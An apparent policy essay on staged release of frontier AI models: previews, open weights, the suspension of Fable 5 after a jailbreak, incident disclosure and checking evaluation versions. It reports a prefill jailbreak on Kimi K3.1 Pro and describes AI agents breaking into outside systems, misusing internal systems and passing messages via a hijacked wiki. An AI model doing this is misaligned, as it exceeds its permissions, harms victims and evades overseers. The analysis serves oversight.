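The calculation assumes that trial users resemble later users, which they rarely do. The GPT-5.6 preview users named in ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* include Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, and Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist. Neither is likely to have spent the fortnight trying to use the model to attack a power station. A trial with forty security firms would also show Heron's maker very little about how the model responds to a lonely teenager or a patient who has misread a prescription.

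The biggest difference between a trial with trusted partners and a public release is that the public includes attackers. Suppose one in every 10,000 public uses of Heron is an attempt to get help with a crime, and one attempt in ten succeeds. In 100 million uses there would be 10,000 attempts and 1,000 successes. If the forty firms include no criminals, they could use the model for years without a single such attempt. Keeping attackers out makes the trial safer, but it also means the company learns little about misuse.

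The company may also miss some failures. If its monitors and staff catch only one in ten, 100,000 uses with no recorded failure could still be followed by up to about 30,000 failures in the next 100 million uses, ten times as many as if they caught every failure.

Uses are also not independent. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it online, and thousands of people may copy it the same day. The failure rate then jumps, although the model has not changed. A few skilled people trying to break the safeguards reveal more about this kind of risk than a large number of ordinary uses. UK AISI found some of its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks within hours, and the 20 companies might never have come across them in normal work.

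A middle stage could make the evidence more representative. After the security firms, Heron's maker could give access to a random 1% of its ordinary customers. If criminals were as common in this group as among the other customers, the company could expect about 100 criminal attempts in the group's first million uses, about ten of them successful. Ten failures are enough to notice and study, but they would do real harm. This stage therefore works best for harms the company can contain, and only after hired attackers have tested the model.

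### When a preview is open to everyone

Companies use the word "preview" for very different launches. Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations at first and the GPT-5.6 preview to about 20 companies, but Google also used the word for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was open to the public. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro among the leading models while it was still a preview, and OpenAI listed it as "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" when comparing GPT-5.6 with rival models in July.

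Calling a release a "preview" can delay evidence when a company ties its safety report to the final version, as Google did with the longer technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose Heron's maker opens "Heron Preview" to everyone on 27 April, promises a system card with the finished model, and finishes the model 60 days later. At a million uses a day, people will have used the preview 60 million times before the card is due. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, it will have failed about 600 times, yet the company can say that its report was on time. The company might also replace the preview with a newer model and never publish the card.

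A company can publish evaluation results as soon as a preview begins. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the first day of the preview and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the day of general release. It held back some evaluation results until general release, but for less than two weeks. The simplest safeguard is to base the disclosure deadline on who can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. California's SB 53 does this in part, through its definition of deployment.

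### Publishing the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a jailbreak, ban an account or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run their own copies, and the company has no such control over those copies. Publishing the weights is therefore the last stage of a release, and it calls for the strongest evidence because the company can respond to what it learns afterwards only by warning people.

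Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro went through this stage in autumn 2026. The company opened the model to users of its apps and API on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It published them that day under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The files are too large for home computers, but many companies could run them.

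Most of the safety evidence available during those 12 days came from Moonshot itself. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although it had not set out to teach it this. It removed security-related material from two stages of training and measured the effect on its own test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which gives the model the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

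Few developers publish a comparison like this, and Moonshot deserves credit for it. But the filtering cut the model's score by only about a tenth and left it far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot justified the release by how the model compares with others. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what is already available. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

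IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the weights, reprints scores that support the claim about relative position. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, against 83% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. However, the American and British testers had measured K3 at 32% on the same benchmark in July. The K3 and K3.1 Pro scores come from different testers and perhaps different settings, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that much more hacking ability was about to become freely available.

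Anyone could put questions to the hosted model before Moonshot released the weights, so Maier's claim on 26 October that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until then is a little too strong. But outsiders did not have Moonshot's private test or the unfiltered version of the model, and publishing the filtered model's weights does not let them check the 90.5%.

No independent safety test of K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. One came out on 9 November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they started each of its answers with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. A company that hosts a model can prevent users from writing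 the start of its answers, but it cannot stop someone who runs their own copy. If the result had come out a week earlier, Moonshot could still have postponed releasing the weights.

Outside testers find this timing hard to avoid. When the American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were due, they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public. The hosted version can also differ from the one people download. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) had to test K3 both with and without the provider's filter. The audit was published on 10 August, two weeks after the weights were due. Giving testers a private copy of the weights before publication would largely solve both problems, though the company would need to trust them not to leak it.

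Those testers should also examine what the model could do after further training. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it on the kind of hacking material that Moonshot left out. OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025 with its downloadable gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biological threats and hacking, then compared it with other models. Even after that training, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" danger level. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

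*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making a model more open in tiers, according to how safe its developer has shown it to be. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, takes a similar view. The company, which publishes weights itself, adds that the stages must move quickly or what defenders learn will go out of date. It also does not think it is enough to show that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities, and Moonshot's case rested mainly on that claim. On the day it launched the hosted model, Moonshot set 4 November as the deadline for releasing the weights. It could instead have made that the earliest date and waited for at least one outside test before releasing them.

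## Evidence that arrives after release, and the power to suspend a model

On 20 May, nine days after Heron becomes available to everyone, a security researcher finds a way past its safeguards. Heron runs only on its maker's servers, so the company can respond within hours, and it normally decides by itself how to respond. In June 2026, however, the US government intervened, and Anthropic took two models offline three days after releasing them.

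### Where late evidence goes

The researcher will probably write to the company, as most users do when they notice something wrong. Many companies encourage such reports with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a programme on the reporting platform HackerOne for people who get past Fable's hacking safeguards, and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Companies also look for flaws themselves. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires Fable customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, although the policy hurts its relationships with customers.

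Some evidence goes to the authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes three channels that the European Commission has opened. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, firms that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with developers can report wrongdoing in confidence. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

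| Source of the evidence | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Users, researchers, bug bounties and the company's own monitoring | The company | Report serious incidents to the authorities; otherwise follow its own policy |
| Outside evaluators | The company, and the government if a government body ran the test | The company has the same duties as above; the government body has no power to stop the model |
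| Incident reports | The AI Office, or California's Office of Emergency Services | Neither has to restrict the model |
| Complaints and whistleblowers | The AI Office, or in California the attorney general or a federal authority | None of them has to restrict the model |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

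But a serious incident generally involves harm, and the researcher's jailbreak has not hurt anyone. Heron's maker could fix it, or decide it doesn't matter, without filing an incident report. A regulator might hear about the weakness only after someone had used it. When Amazon's researchers found a similar weakness in Fable 5, the government learned of it during a phone call about something else.

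### Fable 5's first three days

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but it said at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks.

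Anthropic itself decided to release the model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned date several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That is weaker than informal clearance, which would require officials to agree to the release.

Later that week, Amazon's researchers got Fable to find software flaws, which its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on an unrelated subject. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also said he was worried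 about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. Axios reported that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan's source, who was familiar with Anthropic, said there had been no sign before the warning that the government saw a national security threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat.

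At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required government permission before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

### How serious was the bypass?

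David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on the Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the barrier between the public model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He rejected the idea that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could be minor.

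Anthropic thought the finding was narrow. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the flaws Fable found in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were simple and already known. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's report. Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

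If Haiku could do it, taking Fable offline kept very little from attackers. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but Amazon does not seem to have disputed her description.

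But the comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable in a few days. An official with Mythos in mind might reasonably have wondered what a more determined attacker would get with the same technique, and Haiku's results cannot show that. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity. The government's case is stronger on the repair, because Anthropic later trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It was reasonable to ask for a filter, but 90 minutes was an unreasonable deadline, and an order against the whole model was a blunt way to get one.

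The two sides mainly disagreed about how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model, and they had no agreed scale for judging this. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. It might score high on how easily someone can turn it into an attack, because Anthropic's own officials called it relatively simple. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores, so both sides could have used it and still disagreed.

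The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked.

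### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. On 26 June the Commerce Department partly relented. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Although Fable was the version with stronger safeguards, it stayed offline, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

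The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, just over 18 days after switching it off. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Anthropic's own list of pledges includes giving the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and promptly reporting significant jailbreaks, so officials should hear of the next one from Anthropic itself.

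Lutnick wrote on X that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. "Approve" suggests an approval system that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The word was fairly accurate for foreign nationals, who could not lawfully use Fable without government permission from 12 to 30 June. No law required approval for American users, who had lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

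Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those conditions. Amodei had argued for a similar power in an essay days earlier. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

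### What neither side published

Amazon does not appear to have released its report, so outsiders know the finding through Anthropic, one reviewer Anthropic chose, and officials who described it in general terms. Some details in the report could help attackers. But Anthropic says the method now rarely works and weaker models can do the same thing, so the case for keeping the whole report secret is fairly weak.

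The government's evidence is even harder to assess. Its letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no specific reason. Just Security pointed out that officials had published neither the order nor its legal basis. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Axios did not name the five other companies that called officials, so readers cannot tell whether any of them compete with Anthropic.

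Semafor reported that the White House had also acted on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak, and no evidence for it seems to have been made public. If true, it would have been a much stronger reason to suspend Mythos than Amazon's finding was to suspend Fable.

The evidence for lifting the order is not available either. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's results would show whether the old safeguards were already good enough. If they were, the suspension achieved little.

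### How long an event can stay unknown

Officials learned of Fable's problem within three days of release. Other evidence took months to come out. That same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

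| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | April (earliest of three) |
| Company discovers it | 19–20 July | 24 July |
| Company starts telling victims | 20 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| From break-in to public disclosure | 10 days | At least 91 days for the earliest |

The public's ten-day wait for OpenAI's disclosure becomes 70 days if counted from the first sign of misuse. OpenAI's agents had been misusing the company's internal systems since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the extent of the misuse.

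The information therefore stayed inside OpenAI while the company prepared to release another model. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, two days before the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack, although an unreleased research model did most of it. It is unclear whether the people who decided to release GPT-5.6 had heard what the internal team saw in May. The early signs came from research models that OpenAI never meant to release, but they would still have helped anyone judging how its agents behave without supervision.

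The AI platform Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

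Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents at the time. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had records of the tests but mostly ran automated checks on a sample of them afterwards. It started a full review on 23 July only because OpenAI had gone public two days earlier. By 24 July, after going through 141,006 test runs, it had identified all three incidents. The two victims it reached had not detected anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer, which is a good argument for telling other developers quickly when something goes wrong.

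Government testers can have the same problem. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

### When Brussels found out

After OpenAI's incident, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them privately before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts can be true, since Benifei sits in the Parliament and the companies briefed the Commission.

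The Commission probably learned of the incidents only shortly before the public did. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and published the next day, so it could have told the Commission of that link about a day early. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and published on the 30th, so it could have given at most six or seven days' notice. Neither company could have warned anyone in April, because neither had made these discoveries yet. The EU Code of Practice's reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an event, so it does not make companies look for such events.

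A third case shows how hard it is to check compliance afterwards. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay". According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

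It is also debatable whether the law required reports on the summer's break-ins. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the AI Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could rely on this exemption for its research model, but the argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. A rule that depends on whether the model is on sale makes little sense to a company whose servers have been broken into, because the harm is the same either way.

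### The power to suspend in the EU and the US

The Commission could not have done what the Commerce Department did in June, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August. Before then, it had trouble even getting access to Mythos. According to IAPP, a spokesperson said the Commission would secure access if needed once its powers began.

Those powers now give the EU a clearer legal route to suspending a model than the United States has. Before the Commission asks a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer questions. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn a model so far.

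The Commerce Department relied on export law instead. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

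| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, written with general-purpose models in mind | Export law, written mainly for goods and technology sent abroad |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department |
| Usual first step | A request for information or a dialogue, with faster action in urgent cases | A confidential letter that takes effect at once |
| Whom it protects | People in the EU | US national security |
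| Whose access it can stop | Customers on the EU market | Foreign nationals anywhere, if the department's reading of the law is right |
| Use against a model by early December 2026 | None known | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Downloading Fable's weights would probably count as an export. But a customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code.

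Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this makes the order hard to justify. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology. The essay adds that the rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department's best reply may be that a foreign company could capture some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, by training a rival model on a large number of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which people can also reverse engineer with effort. The rules on foreigners inside the country still exempt that software in its finished form.

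Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

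No court appears to have settled the question before the government lifted the controls. A future administration could therefore send another such letter. A company with a new model would then have to decide overnight whether to obey or risk criminal penalties, and most would probably obey.

Even a lawful order from the Commerce Department could restrict only foreigners' access, though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept Fable open to every US citizen while the jailbreak still worked. The EU power suits this kind of problem better because the Commission can act on the risk itself. But the Commission is likely to be slow, since officials must first learn of the problem and build a case.

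### What a suspension costs

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable into its products when it lost access. It sued the government on 23 June. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion, which employs developers in Canada, argues that no existing export category covers a model used over the internet. Legion also said each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

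That claim is a little surprising, given that Fable had been available for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and Legion had presumably operated without Fable before 9 June. But a firm that has rebuilt its product around a new model cannot always switch back quickly. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search their systems for anything that called Fable, including tools that move to the newest model automatically, and to check a replacement against their own policies and promises to customers. This would take far longer after a year of use. A suspension disrupts users least soon after release, when there is also the least evidence about the model.

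Some of the harm was to security. For two weeks, partners could not use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. The order also shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some who might have helped to fix the bypass. Jimmy Goodrich, an export control specialist who spoke to Reuters for *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, criticised the order for stopping even British and Canadian employees from doing research.

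Fable's users still faced problems after the model returned. The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic sends those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints that the model now also refused basic biology questions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* noted that defenders, some of whom already found the old safeguards too strict, would probably have an even harder time.

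The suspension may also make companies less willing to report what they find. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its finding led to the suspension of Anthropic's most advanced public model for more than two weeks. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon staff joked that the company had "snitched". A firm that depends on Heron might now hesitate to mention a modest weakness to an official, while a rival of Heron's maker would have a new reason to exaggerate one.

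When the researcher writes on 20 May, Heron's maker has less disruptive options than switching off the whole model. It can send questions about hacking to an older model while it works on a repair, which would annoy the security firms but keep a hospital's chatbot running. If the jailbreak also works for biological weapons, it can redirect biology questions too. It should consider switching off the whole model only if the technique works across most dangerous subjects, or if attackers are already using it and narrower blocks fail. An authority with the power to suspend the model could follow the same steps, but it would need to see the researcher's report, and current rules don't require anyone to send it.

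## How outsiders can check the date, version and completeness of an evaluation

Heron's system card comes out on 11 May and reports that the model gave harmful answers to 9 of 400 dangerous biology questions. A hospital that wants to rely on this figure needs to know when the company ran the test, whether it tested the version now on sale, and whether it ran other tests with worse results. The company made the release decision itself, so no authority had to check these points before launch.

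The hospital mostly has to take the company's word for the evaluation's date, version and completeness. But the company could prove much of this with little effort and without publishing anything dangerous.

### When the test took place

The disclosure lag leaves out when the testing took place, and two reporting standards ask developers for the missing dates.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. One item covers how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before the company deployed the model. A report gets partial credit for a general statement and full credit for a rough number of days or a date range. In the sample answer, the tests were complete by 23 December, the team discussed them from 1 to 15 January, and the model came out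 on 25 January.

Heron's maker understood the model's biology result on 30 March and released the model on 27 April, so it could report a gap of 28 days. But its leaders made their decision on 20 April, so the result could have influenced them only during the first 21 days. The item would be more useful if it measured the time to the decision instead of the release.

The checklist behind Evaluation Cards, the reporting format developed by Reuel and colleagues, also includes a timeline from the running of a test to the release of the results, which audiences received them at each stage, and what that order means for interpretation or governance. Heron's timeline would show that the regulator got the biology result on 22 April, two days after the decision, which a reader cannot learn from the number of days alone.

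Developers have met such standards only in part. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. None met the other seven. Individual reports did much worse. For any single test, Gemini's report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied. The three assessors had helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail, so most others from that spring would probably have scored lower.

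Reuel and colleagues scored benchmarks on the checklist items that can usually be checked in published documents. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of that information. That figure does not show the timing items separately, and even when a report gives a date, it is only the developer's statement.

### Whether it describes the model people now use

Suppose a hospital's software requests a model by name, such as "heron". That name may be an alias, a label that the company can point to a different model at any time. If the company retrains Heron in June and points the alias to the new model, the hospital's requests will go to that model while the system card still describes the old one. To avoid this, the company can offer a snapshot identifier, such as "heron-0427", which always refers to the same version.

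DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while serving ten documented releases under it. Companies can also change a product without altering the model, by rewriting the system prompt, adjusting a safety filter or sending some requests to a cheaper model. These changes can affect safety as much as retraining does.

In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can trace a published safety report to the system customers are using. They call a change silent if it materially affects what users experience and the company does not disclose it. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between chatbots and programming interfaces, the retirement of old models, safety reports, reproducibility and monitoring by outsiders. Most questions had a yes-or-no answer, and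 the maximum score was 37.

The average score was 16.4, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, followed by AI21 with 12 and Meta with 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

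| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Repeats its safety evaluations for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of models sold side by side, such as a standard and a "mini" one | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can use to stay on one version | 5 of 9 |
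| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which version each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version tested, in a form customers can request | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model being served is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which exact version runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

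Most of the companies therefore publish real safety results but don't tie them to a fixed version that an outsider can check. Abraham and Bucknall call this "transparency without verifiability".

The GPT-5 system card, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while software developers can request a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to matching its results to a released version. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot, and its identifiers for recent models each refer to one fixed version. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest achieved by any of several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so they do not describe the exact model released.

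The three zeros are not equally serious. Tying usage policies to versions would help an auditor work out which rules applied during a test, but one policy for a whole service is reasonable. Failing to identify the chatbot's version is more serious, because a regulator who sees a dangerous answer in the chatbot cannot tell whether businesses get the same model through the programming interface.

Verifying which model a company is serving is the hardest of the three checks. The company's servers usually return a model name with each answer, but the company chooses that name, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights, system prompt or filters behind it. Eight of the nine companies did not name the tested version in their system cards, although doing so would take one line.

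The study is limited because one person assigned the scores, and the second author checked the evidence but did not rescore the companies. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, of the companies that document behaviour changes in existing versions. A low score means that the public cannot verify something, but the company may still keep good records internally.

Changes can also come from the cloud services that host other companies' models. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven of these services separately. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so Azure customers may get different answers than OpenAI's direct customers do. Amazon planned to keep Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service.

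Some hosts already do better. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents, so any change produces a new identifier. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but its example shows that fixed identifiers are practical. Together AI discloses how precisely it stores each model's numbers, which can affect the model's answers.

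Outsiders can also test for changes themselves. Suppose the hospital sends Heron the same 500 questions on 11 May and 20 June, and the model refuses 50 the first time and 80 the second. If nothing had changed, random variation would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons, so the hospital has good reason to ask the company what happened. The test cannot show whether the company retrained the model or tightened a filter.

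Contracts may restrict outside testing. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and Abraham and Bucknall think five other companies' broader clauses against using their services to compete could also cover it. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. They also want set triggers for disclosure. A large shift in abilities would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a filter or system prompt would require a logged notice.

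A test can also change while keeping the same name. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI had used an easier, single-answer form of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder form that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that a reader of the o3 card would have missed.

### Whether the developer left results out

Suppose Heron's safeguards are too weak, but any one test has a 20% chance of making them look adequate. If the company runs five independent tests and publishes only the most favorable result, the chance that this result is reassuring is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Although the company has reported the published test accurately, omitting the other four misleads readers, just as unpublished drug company trials have misled doctors.

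Registration is the standard remedy in other sciences. Before running a test, researchers file a plan with a public registry or another outside body that records the date. Heron's plan would list the version to be tested, the questions, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a failure. Readers can later compare the plan with the report.

Registration is rare in AI. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" and shows why it matters. In that study, the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent difference in safety or reverse it. Reuel and colleagues found no registration link for any of the 635 benchmarks they examined, but the field for that link is part of a new format they created, so few people would have had a reason to fill it in.

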